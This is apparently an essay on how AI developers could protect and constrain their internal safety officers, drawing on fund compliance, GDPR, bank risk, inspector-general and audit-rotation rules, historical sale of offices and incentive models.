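The law already protects some officers in private firms from managers. An American investment fund must have a chief compliance officer, who administers its policies for obeying securities law. The fund usually has its own board but relies on a separate firm, the adviser, to manage its money. The adviser earns fees from the fund and may find a strict compliance officer inconvenient.

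The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, responded in 2003 with Rule 38a-1. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 270.38a–1* (2016), requires the approval of the fund's board for the officer's appointment and pay. That approval must include a majority of the independent directors, those without a disqualifying interest in the fund's business. Removing the officer requires the same approval.

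The rule doesn't list permitted grounds for removal, so the directors can dismiss an officer without proving misconduct, for example because the officer is lazy, incompetent or suspiciously close to one of the fund's suppliers. But the adviser can't dismiss the officer on its own. This is a sensible way to guard against both kinds of capture, because it protects the officer from the people under supervision and keeps the officer answerable to the directors.

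The wording also covers transfers. It applies to removal from the officer's "responsibilities", so an adviser can't get around it by moving the officer to another job. The rule wouldn't stop an officer from accepting an attractive offer and resigning. Under such a rule, OpenAI's board would have had to approve a forced transfer of a head of preparedness but not a voluntary one.

The officer can also go to the board without going through management. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the officer to report every material compliance matter since the last report and to meet separately with the independent directors at least once a year. The same rule forbids staff of the fund or its adviser from coercing or misleading the officer.

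A protected officer still needs good relations with managers. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *The Board/CCO Relationship* stresses that directors may hire and fire the compliance officer and can stop the adviser from doing so, but also that an effective officer needs a strong relationship with the adviser's staff. Directors of an AI developer could likewise protect a safety officer's job, but the officer would still depend on colleagues for information.

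Regulators have used versions of this design elsewhere in finance. A US federal regulation (eCFR) requires a majority of the board to approve the pay and removal of the compliance officer at a dealer in security-based swaps, a type of derivative. For swap data repositories, which store records of such trades, US law (FindLaw) requires the board to appoint the compliance officer, approve the officer's pay and meet the officer every year. The officer may not belong to the legal department. However, the repository's senior officer may carry out these duties in place of the board. A developer that copied this exception would let its chief executive choose the safety officer.

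### Data protection officers in Europe

European law limits the reasons for which a company can dismiss its data protection officer, but leaves the decision with the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint one of these officers, who advises on the law and monitors how the organisation uses personal data. *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires the organisation to involve the officer in good time, provide resources and access to data, and give no instructions about how to do the job. The organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

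A company that wants to remove an officer will therefore give some other reason, such as poor performance or a reorganisation, and the officer will have to show that the reason is false. Data protection officers also have a less independent reporting line than the fund officer does. They report to the highest level of management, which at an AI developer would usually include the chief executive.

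German law goes further. A company that must appoint a data protection officer can dismiss an internal one only for just cause, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's tasks. The CJEU, the European Union's highest court, considered this rule in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz had dismissed its officer because it was restructuring and had outsourced its legal and data protection work. German courts held that this wasn't just cause, and the company argued that the German rule was stricter than European law permitted.

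The CJEU upheld the German rule on the condition that national protection does not defeat the purpose of the GDPR, for example by keeping in office someone who no longer has the necessary qualifications or doesn't carry out the duties properly. Helbing adds in *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* that the German protection covers internal officers only. An outside officer has whatever protection the service contract provides.

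The facts of *Leistritz* are useful to AI developers because OpenAI changed its safety leadership largely through reorganisations. A ban on retaliation does little against those, since the company can usually offer a business reason. A just-cause rule like Germany's puts the burden on the company to justify the dismissal. But some reorganisations are sensible, and a court or arbitrator would have to decide which ones count as just cause.

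In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU again accepted strict national protection, under the same condition. According to CMS's *CJEU issues landmark ruling on DPO dismissals and conflicts of interest*, the company dismissed its data protection officer from that post, arguing that it was incompatible with his other role as chair of the works council, the body that represents employees. The court explained that a conflict exists if an officer's other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because officers would then be checking their own decisions. National courts have to decide case by case whether there is a conflict.

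A similar test for AI developers would be whether the safety officer also decides how the company trains its models. It would raise doubts about an RSO who is also chief science officer, and about OpenAI's combined post for research and safety. The test also limits capture by the holder, since the company could legitimately act against an officer who has accumulated incompatible powers.

### Chief risk officers in banks

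A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose and can challenge the people who want to take more risk. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, issued guidance on the post. Its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) calls for the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. The officer should also have direct access to the board and no responsibility for a business that earns revenue.

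The principles also say that a bank should publicly disclose the removal of a risk officer and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. They do not list acceptable reasons, so directors can still remove a bad officer. But the directors have to explain the decision to a supervisor who can ask further questions, and a bank that keeps losing risk officers will attract attention.

The Basel principles have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, and American law adopts them only in part. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, a large bank holding company must appoint a chief risk officer with relevant experience. The officer reports to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive, and the officer's pay must be consistent with providing an objective assessment of risk. Regulation YY doesn't require the board to approve the officer's dismissal, and it doesn't specify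 grounds for dismissal.

| Officer | Who appoints | Who removes | Permitted grounds | Who hears of a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fund compliance officer (Rule 38a-1) | The fund, with approval from the board and most independent directors | The board, including most independent directors | None listed | The directors, because they vote on it |
| EU data protection officer (GDPR) | The organisation | The organisation | Any reason except performance of the officer's tasks | Article 38 names nobody |
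| German internal data protection officer | The organisation | The organisation | Just cause | No extra rule in Article 38 |
| Bank chief risk officer (Basel) | The bank, with approval from the board or its risk committee | The same | None listed | The public and the supervisor |
| Bank chief risk officer (Regulation YY) | The bank | The bank | None listed | No special rule |

The fund rule is probably the best starting point for a safety officer, because it takes the removal decision away from the chief executive while still allowing the officer to be removed. The Basel rule on disclosure could be added to it with little downside. A just-cause rule protects the officer more, but it also makes it harder to remove one who trades approvals for favours.

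### Evidence from banks in the financial crisis

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared American banks whose risk officer reported to the board with those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. They measured each bank's performance in 2007 and 2008 by the return on its shares and its return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital). They adjusted for the chief executive's shareholding and the board's size and independence.

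Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had less negative share returns in a crisis than other banks, and the difference was statistically significant. The usual measures of good governance, such as a more independent board, mostly had no clear relation to performance, and some had a negative one. This suggests that the reporting line wasn't simply a proxy for a well-designed board. But a statistically significant difference is one that chance would seldom produce, and it may still be small. A developer can't tell from this result how much a new reporting line would be worth.

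Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. They compared it with tail risk, measured by the average loss on a bank's shares on its worst trading days. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. The relationship with tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010, when they compared each year's tail risk with the previous year's index.

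The index includes whether the bank has a chief risk officer, whether that person is an executive, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. It also reflects the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Most of these measure rank and attention to risk, and none shows whether the chief executive could dismiss the officer at will. They therefore support the case for a senior safety officer at least as much as the case for a protected one.

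Both studies find correlations, which could have several explanations. Cautious directors might both avoid mortgage bonds and want the risk officer to report to them directly. Their bank would then avoid the worst losses even if the reporting line contributed nothing. A regulator that pressed some banks both to reduce risk and to reorganise would produce the same pattern. Using the previous year's index, as Ellul and Yerramilli did, helps establish which came first, but it doesn't account for differences in caution that last for years.

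The evidence could also understate the value of strong risk management, since a bank in a risky business may hire a powerful risk officer because it needs one. A better test would compare similar banks after a law had forced only some of them to change whom the risk officer reports to.

Share returns measure how a bank's owners fared, but a safety officer at an AI developer is supposed to protect everyone else too. A bank's risk officer can also learn from decades of loans and defaults, while an officer judging a new model may have only a few weeks of tests. The bank studies make it more plausible that a direct line to the board would help at AI developers, but they don't show that protecting the officer from removal works.

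### The dismissed inspectors general

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and other misconduct inside American federal agencies. Like safety officers, they work within the organisation they examine. A president may remove them, but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Government Executive, 2025).

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without meeting either requirement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the president's personnel office sent a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight of them sued in February. Between March and May, the president nominated replacements for four of the eight.

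The government's lawyers argued that the president could remove inspectors general at any time. They pointed out that the duty to notify Congress was in a separate sentence from the power to remove, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but she doubted whether Congress could bind him in this way and postponed the final ruling on the merits.

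The judge still refused to reinstate the inspectors. The law required 30 days' notice and an explanation, so if she had reinstated them, the president could have given notice and removed them again a month later. She ruled that losing those 30 days was "not irreparable harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026 the two sides were still preparing their next motions, and no court had granted the inspectors any relief.

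The failure was partly due to the statute, which protected the inspectors from sudden dismissal but not from dismissal for bad reasons, so a court could restore very little. The delay did further damage, because the inspectors lost their access on the first day and waited eight months for a ruling while the president chose their successors. A safety officer would be in an even weaker position, because a release may be days away and American courts seldom order a private employer to take back a senior employee.

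A developer could adopt a better rule, under which a dismissal takes effect only after the board has voted and the officer keeps the post and access to information until then. If the chief executive alleges serious misconduct, continued access may be dangerous, so the board could suspend the officer for a short, fixed period and choose the stand-in itself.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the limits of the analogy

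The FTC's commissioners had stronger protection than the inspectors general. The law let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two Democrats, without claiming any of these grounds. He told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case and ruled against her, six to three, on 29 June 2026.

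The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. In its view, officers who use that power must answer to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure.

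Caputo used these agencies as his model, and most of them have now lost the removal protection he wanted to copy. The Federal Reserve, his main example, kept it. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the institution's "distinct historical tradition", as the Congressional Research Service explains. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

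None of this makes Caputo's proposal unlawful for a company, because the Court interpreted the president's constitutional powers, which the chief executive of an AI developer does not have. A chief executive's authority to dismiss staff comes from the board, and the board can keep part of that authority for itself.

The Court's reasoning still contains a serious argument against protection. When one person is in charge, the public knows whom to blame, but that person can't fairly be blamed for the work of a subordinate they can't remove. According to the official summary of the decision, the Court objected to rules that would "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". A chief executive could make the same complaint about a safety officer who blocks releases for poor reasons.

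The complaint is strongest against an officer whom nobody can remove. Under a rule like the one for investment funds, the chief executive can ask the board to dismiss the officer, so the directors are responsible for the officer's work even though the chief executive no longer is. But the Court observed that agencies free from the president often become more subservient to Congress. A safety officer free from the chief executive may similarly start to please the directors, and would then have gained little if the directors mainly want growth.

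*Trump v. Cook* also shows why procedure matters even when the law requires cause for dismissal. The president claimed to have cause to dismiss Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. A chief executive who wants to remove a safety officer can usually find something to allege, such as a missed deadline or a harsh email. A pretext is harder to use if the officer has a right to see the allegation and answer it before the directors vote.

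Cook also had the advantage of keeping her job during her lawsuit. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* recounts that a district court ordered the government to leave her in the post while the case continued, and an appeals court declined to suspend the order. Slaughter lost that protection when the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement, and the inspectors general never had it.

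American law on dismissing less senior officials is unsettled. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported in August 2026 that a federal appeals court would hear the case of two dismissed immigration judges that autumn. The government argues that the president can also remove these lower-ranking officers without cause. AI developers face a similar question, because a rule that protects only the safety officer leaves the chief executive free to dismiss the evaluators who supply the officer's evidence.

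### Making an empty post costly

The Congressional Research Service lists ways Congress could still limit a president's influence over commissions. One is a quorum rule, which bars an agency from acting when too few of its members are in office. The president can dismiss any member, but the agency may then be unable to act until the Senate confirms enough replacements.

An AI developer could adapt this by barring the release of any model covered by its safety framework while the safety officer's post is empty. A chief executive who forced the officer out just before a launch would then delay it. The rule would also discourage long vacancies like the one in OpenAI's preparedness post.

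Such a rule needs a deputy whom the board has approved in advance. Without one, a safety officer could win concessions by threatening to resign the week before a release, and an officer's illness could block a release as effectively as a veto. The deputy should have the same protection as the officer, or the chief executive could remove the officer and pressure the deputy.

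## The case for limiting what the holder can do with the office

People who want to limit what a safety officer can do with the post mostly accept that the officer needs some protection from the chief executive, but they worry that a well-protected officer will start to behave like the post's owner. For centuries, the hardest officials to dismiss were those who did own their jobs. A judge who had bought his seat could sell it or leave it to his son, and the king could not easily remove him.

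### Offices that were property

By the late Middle Ages, French officials could pass their posts to a successor if the king agreed and received a fee. An official who resigned in someone's favour had to live another forty days, or the post returned to the crown. In 1604 Henry IV waived this rule for officials who paid a yearly tax of one-sixtieth of the office's value, as the historian Dominique Le Page explains. The tax was called the paulette, after Charles Paulet, the financier who first collected it. In the 17th century a councillor's seat in one of the high courts sold for 100,000 livres. An owner taxed on that price could keep the right to pass on the seat for about 1,667 livres a year.

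The French study *L’Édit de la Paulette (1604)* argues that the edict changed the nature of these posts by giving officeholders property rights in them. The crown wanted money, so it kept creating posts to sell. Kim quotes a contemporary who joked that whenever the king created one, "it pleased God to create a fool to buy it". Buyers expected a return, and judges took fees from the people whose cases they heard. Many critics blamed the judges' greed for long and expensive trials.

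Ownership did make judges more independent. The high courts could object to royal edicts, and the king could not simply give an objector's seat to someone more obliging. Montesquieu, who inherited a judicial post from his uncle and later sold it, defended the practice on other grounds in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He thought families would prepare their sons for public duties that few people would take on out of virtue. But the system did little to protect litigants from the judges.

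From 1683 to 1871, British infantry and cavalry officers could buy ranks up to colonel. The price was formally a bond for good behaviour, which an officer forfeited for cowardice, desertion or gross misconduct. The army never sold commissions in the engineers or the artillery, where an officer's poor training would soon have shown.

Both countries had to pay to get the posts back. France's revolutionaries abolished the sale of offices in 1789 and reimbursed the owners, and Britain compensated its officers when it ended purchase. Doyle (2009) notes in *The Price of Offices in Pre-Revolutionary France* that sales still returned for certain public functions in the early 19th century. In *The Sale of Offices in French History*, he describes a late remnant of the practice, the monopoly of 400 official auctioneers, which French ministers decided to end only in 1995.

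The holder of a safety post who trades approvals, stays as long as they like and chooses their successor has much of the control that French judges once bought with their offices, even though no AI developer sells its safety posts.

### Why a modern official doesn't own the post

The German sociologist Max Weber described the modern official in *Economy and Society* (1922). Such an official earns a salary instead of living off fees, works with the organisation's money and equipment, keeps written files that stay with the organisation, and can't sell or bequeath the post. The organisation can then replace one official with another and expect the same rules to apply to the same case.

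Weber also saw that someone can have a right to stay in a post without owning it. Judges, for example, have secure tenure so that they can apply the law without fear, not so that they can profit from the office. Protecting a safety officer from removal needs the same justification.

Weber is less helpful on whom the officer should obey. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that an official who objects to an order should still carry it out as though they agreed with it if the superior insists. A safety officer who followed that advice would approve every release the chief executive insisted on.

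American courts have ruled that people do not own the posts they occupy, whether public or private. In *Taylor v. Beckham* (1900), William Taylor had taken office as governor of Kentucky, but the state legislature decided that his opponent had won the election. Taylor argued that the state had taken his property without due process. The Supreme Court replied that public offices are "mere agencies or trusts, and not property as such". Later decisions gave many public employees a kind of property interest in their jobs, which entitles them to a fair procedure before dismissal but does not allow them to sell the job.

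*Rosenfeld v. Black* (1971) dealt with a private position. The bank Lazard Frères managed an investment fund and arranged for another firm to take over, in return for shares in that firm's parent company. Some of the fund's shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court let their claim proceed, holding that a fiduciary, someone who must act in another's interests, may not profit from handing over the position. The court reasoned that a fiduciary who influences the choice of a successor should think only of the beneficiaries, and that the surest safeguard was to rule out personal gain. In 1975 Congress relaxed the rule for fund managers, who may now keep such a profit if they meet conditions that protect the fund.

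Neither ruling automatically covers a safety officer, who holds no public office and may not count as a fiduciary. A developer that wants the same rule should state in the mandate that the holder may not accept anything of value for using the post in a particular way or for giving it up.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled how an organisation can stop a supervisor from siding with the people they supervise. In the model, a principal wants good work but can't observe it directly. An agent does the work and knows more about it than the principal. A supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent and can report it or hide it, but can't forge it. The agent can pay the supervisor to keep quiet. Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts that leave the supervisor and agent with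 no reason to collude.

At an AI developer, the board is the principal, management is the agent and the safety officer is the supervisor. Suppose the officer finds that a model is too dangerous to release. Let *G* be management's gain if the officer stays silent, and let *k* be the share of that gain that can reach the officer. The most that silence can be worth to the officer is *kG*, so the reward *R* for an honest adverse report must satisfy

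*R* ≥ *kG*.

The share *k* is usually well below one because managers can rarely pay an officer in cash. They can offer a promotion, more staff or a glowing reference, but these may be worth much less to the officer than the release is worth to the company. Tirole's later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont explicitly allowed for such losses.

If, for illustration, *G* is $100 million and *k* is 0.05, the reward must be at least $5 million. If the board can reduce *k* to 0.01, a reward of $1 million is enough. Reducing *k* is often cheaper than paying the larger reward, because the board has to pay the reward every time the officer reports a danger, but to reduce *k* it may only need to stop the chief executive from deciding the officer's next job.

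A large reward also creates a risk. The supervisor in Tirole's model can't forge evidence, but a safety officer has to interpret ambiguous test results. An officer who earned $5 million for each adverse report would have a strong reason to interpret those results as signs of danger. The formula is therefore more useful for finding and blocking ways to influence the officer than for setting a bonus.

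### What an officer with shares loses from a delay

An officer who owns shares in the developer may have a reason to approve a release even if nobody offers anything in return. If delaying the release would lower the share price by 1%, for example, an officer with $20 million in shares would lose $200,000.

Shareholders also suffer if a model causes a disaster. But suppose the release carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, and the delay would prevent that accident. The officer's expected loss from releasing now is 0.5% of $20 million, or $100,000, which is less than the cost of waiting. The officer would gain financially from waiting only if the chance of an accident were above 2%. The public might want to wait at a far lower chance, because most of the people harmed would own no shares.

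The sums are much larger for a founder. Jared Kaplan was still Anthropic's RSO in December 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he would keep 238,972,792 shares after the company's planned stock market listing. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* valued fellow founder Tom Brown's slightly larger stake at nearly $24 billion if the company were worth $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, Kaplan's shares would be worth roughly $23 billion, and a 1% fall would cost him about $230 million on paper.

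Each founder has pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes, so Kaplan would personally bear about $46 million of that loss. The pledge may not weaken the incentive much, since donors can care a lot about how much their causes receive. None of this suggests that Kaplan has judged a model leniently, but a founder's stake creates a conflict of interest that no realistic bonus for honesty could outweigh.

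### Limits on shares and deferred pay

The simplest remedy is for a safety officer to own no shares in the company. In the United States, the partners responsible for an audit already may not own shares in the client. Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports, and everyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain, from having a financial interest in the company. None of these people may have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic, or live with anyone who works there.

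A newly hired officer could take cash instead of shares and sell any they already own. The limit on owning shares should also cover rivals' shares, because an officer who held them could profit by delaying their own employer's releases. The developer would have to pay more cash to compete with offers that include shares, and some good candidates would still turn the job down. A founder is unlikely to sell $23 billion of shares to keep one of several titles, so the practical choice is to give the post to someone else or to require a second approval from a person who owns no shares.

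Deferred pay gives the holder something to lose by misusing the office. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a pay scheme for police and other enforcers, who can earn more from bribes than from doing their jobs. New enforcers would pay an entrance fee equal to the gain they could expect from misconduct. They would receive the income on that fee as extra salary while they worked, and a pension worth about as much as the fee if they served honestly until retirement. An enforcer dismissed for misconduct would lose both the extra salary and the pension. The British army's bond for good behaviour worked on a similar principle.

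An entrance fee would exclude anyone who couldn't afford it, but a developer could instead pay part of the officer's salary several years late. If the board discovers a corrupt silence with probability *p*, and the officer then loses deferred pay of *L*, the average penalty is *pL*. To remove the temptation without any reward for honesty, *L* must be at least *kG*/*p*. With the same illustrative *kG* of $5 million and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the minimum is $25 million. If *k* falls to 0.01, the minimum falls to $5 million. Deferred pay isn't enough on its own at these sums, and it works best once other rules have made a deal less valuable and easier to discover.

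Whoever can cancel deferred pay also has power over the officer. If the chief executive can call an honest refusal misconduct, the scheme will help management capture the role. The contract should list the grounds for forfeiture, such as taking a benefit in return for an approval, and let independent directors or an arbitrator decide whether any of them applies. The deferred pay should also be in cash or a broad investment fund, because company shares would give the officer a stake in the share price again.

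### Waiting periods before the next job

An officer who hopes for a job with a rival may reveal what unreleased models can do, or treat that rival gently when the two companies negotiate over safety. A waiting period between the jobs makes this less tempting and gives the officer's secrets time to go out of date.

California voids most agreements that stop someone from working for a competitor, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both based there. A developer could instead keep the officer employed through a paid notice period, without access to new models. A court might still reject this arrangement if it amounted to a ban on joining a competitor. The notice period should be short, perhaps six months, because experience gained at one developer can make another safer. OpenAI presumably hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic for this reason.

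A waiting period matters at least as much for jobs inside the same company. A chief executive who wants a lenient officer can easily increase *k* by offering a well-paid post in the product division. Barring the holder from such posts for a year or two would make the offer much less attractive. American law has a similar rule for audits. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

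### Written reasons, two signatures and handovers

An officer who has to give written reasons finds it harder to sell a decision. The reasons should set out the test results, the rule that applies and how the officer read that rule. If the officer rejects a set of safeguards in March and accepts the same ones in May, a later reader can ask what changed. The governance section of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require the Responsible Scaling Officer to record how they interpret the rules. A private log open to the directors would make it riskier for an officer to sell a favourable interpretation, without revealing secrets to the public.

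Requiring two safety officers to sign an approval makes capture by management harder, but it also lets either officer withhold a signature in return for favours. Suppose each officer independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. Adding the second officer cuts the chance that management can get an improper approval from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance that at least one officer would hold up a release for favours from 10% to 19%. A developer can reduce this problem by letting an officer acting alone delay a release for up to, say, two weeks, and sending longer disagreements to the board.

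The two signatures also need to come from people with different interests. If both officers own shares or hope for promotion by the same executive, they are likely to give in to the same pressure. When Anthropic's chief executive co-signs a risk report, the second signature can guard against an RSO who is too generous to a friend, but hardly against management's influence over the RSO.

An outgoing officer should have no vote on their successor. An officer who can promise the post to a colleague can trade it for favors, and a friendly successor has a reason not to look into old decisions. The board could still ask the outgoing officer for a written description of the skills the job requires, since they know the work better than most directors.

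A formal handover makes it easier to find bargains the outgoing officer struck with managers. The outgoing officer gives the successor a list of open cases, disputed interpretations and promises made to managers, and both sign it. The company ends the outgoing officer's special access on the same day. The mandate could also provide that any promise missing from the list lapses. A manager with a private deal would then have to reveal it to the new officer or lose what the old one promised.

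### Fixed terms and rotation

With a fixed term, an officer who trades favours knows when a successor will read the files. If the term can't be renewed, the officer also has no reason to please whoever would otherwise decide on renewal. But towards the end of the term, the officer will start to think about the next job, so waiting periods and deferred pay matter most then.

Rotation also wastes expertise, and the best evidence on that loss comes from accounting. The lead partner on an American listed company's audit must leave the role after five years and cannot return for another five. The audit firm usually keeps the client, so researchers can study what happens when only the person changes.

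Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, studied Australian companies before rotation of audit partners became compulsory there. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail. Long relationships may have made them lenient, but the study found no link between long tenure and abnormal accruals, a common sign of manipulated profits.

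A Chinese study gives more direct support for rotation. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang counted the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections became more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partners may have required more corrections because they knew that a colleague would soon see their work.

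American results are less favourable. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt and colleagues, 2014) found lower-quality accounts in the first two years after a change of partner. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used data from the American audit regulator, found on average no decline in quality over a partner's five-year term and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. Audit hours fell during a partner's tenure, which suggests each new partner had to spend time learning about the client.

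Rotating safety officers would probably be harder for an AI developer than rotating audit partners is for an audit firm. An audit partner leaves behind trained staff and accounting rules that change slowly, while AI developers often rewrite their safety policies. There are also many more qualified audit partners than people who can judge a frontier model. But the Chinese result suggests that a board could get some of the benefit more easily by having an outsider reread a sample of the officer's decisions every year, so that the officer knows any decision might be reread.

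A five-year term would be longer than Anthropic's RSO post has existed. A single term of three or four years is probably a better starting point, with the successor working alongside the outgoing officer for the last few months.

### Complaints about Anthropic's RSO

A limit on the holder works only if somebody can enforce it. The procedure for reporting breaches that Anthropic published in December 2025 sent complaints about the RSO directly to the company's president, according to AIWI. In its changelog, Anthropic described its March 2026 update as expanding the reporting channels and letting staff make informal inquiries. Its main policy now also sends complaints about the RSO to a board member.

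That board member can still be an insider. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that its president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board, so a complaint sent only to her would meet the rule. She is a co-founder, like Kaplan, and her brother is the chief executive, who approves risk reports jointly with the RSO. A complaint about one of those approvals would also concern his decision. Anthropic would not let an outside reviewer judge the same report if the reviewer had a relative at the company.

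The policy promises a prompt investigation but doesn't specify who will carry it out. It also doesn't bar the RSO from interpreting the rule they allegedly broke. A better procedure would send the complaint to a director who is neither an executive nor a founder, let that director hire an outside investigator, and have a deputy interpret the rule in the meantime.

Anthropic has some useful checks. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including those that an investigation didn't substantiate. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound. Staff can at least read the procedure, whereas four of the six large developers that AIWI follows had not published theirs.

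Staff still have reason to be cautious about complaining. AIWI reports that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the person had first complained internally. The figure is high partly because internal complaints are common, since whistleblowers had also complained internally first in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021. Even so, a procedure for complaints about the RSO has to protect the people who complain, or few staff will use it.

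### Non-disparagement terms and equity at OpenAI

Rules on departing staff can also go too far, as they did at OpenAI. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. He said he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

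Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. But Vox then published company documents, with his signature on them, that gave OpenAI powers to take vested equity back. Within days the company told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless OpenAI had made the same promise to them.

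Under OpenAI's terms, as in the Becker and Stigler scheme, staff earned the money first and could lose it later, but they could lose it for speaking out rather than for corruption. A safety officer in Kokotajlo's position would have had to choose between a fortune and the right to warn the public. The grounds for forfeiture therefore need to be narrow, and management shouldn't decide whether the officer has met them.

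Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 McCandlish, then its RSO, acknowledged in an online forum that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He wrote that it had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's current policy also lets people disclose that such a clause exists.

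In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a broader rule in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under the proposal, developers would not enforce any agreement that stopped staff from criticising them over risks, and staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Staff would make confidential information public only if those channels didn't exist or had failed, and companies could still protect trade secrets. This is a sensible limit on the holder of a safety role, because it bars the holder from selling secrets but doesn't let the company hide a danger.

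### The charge that safety staff serve a private cause

Some critics think safety staff already use their posts to advance their own cause. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". After OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman that November, another investor, Vinod Khosla, blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously.

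Someone can believe in the purpose of a job without capturing it. A developer that publishes a policy on catastrophic risk will naturally hire people who worry about catastrophes, just as a hospital hires people who worry about infection. Andreessen's point about pay also applies to executives and investors, who stand to gain far more from fast releases than most safety staff could earn from slow ones.

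The critics are still right to worry about officers who pursue a cause dishonestly. An officer who thinks that all frontier AI is too dangerous might bury a reassuring test result or interpret a threshold so strictly that no model could pass. The officer's reward is the satisfaction of slowing AI down, or the approval of friends and future employers who want the same thing. Management pays nothing for this, so Tirole's formula doesn't cover it, and limits on shares won't prevent it. Requiring written reasons is a better defence, especially if a second officer who is less worried about AI has to read them. Directors can then ask whether a refusal is based on the policy or on a belief that isn't in it.

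Leaks are harder to judge because the same act can look like a breach of trust or like safety work. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also believed that he was dismissed partly because of a memo he had sent to the board criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure. A written rule on what safety staff may show to outside experts, and who can approve an exception, would have given both sides a clearer basis for their arguments.

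## The case for splitting the work among several functions

A developer can avoid giving any one officer a lot of power, rather than relying on limits on shares, terms and future jobs to restrain a powerful one. Supporters of this approach want some people to take risks, others to monitor them, and others to check the monitoring. A chief executive who wanted to hide a dangerous test result would then need help from several people, each with less power to trade for personal gain.

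### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide the work this way under the three lines model, formerly called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI developer could use it.

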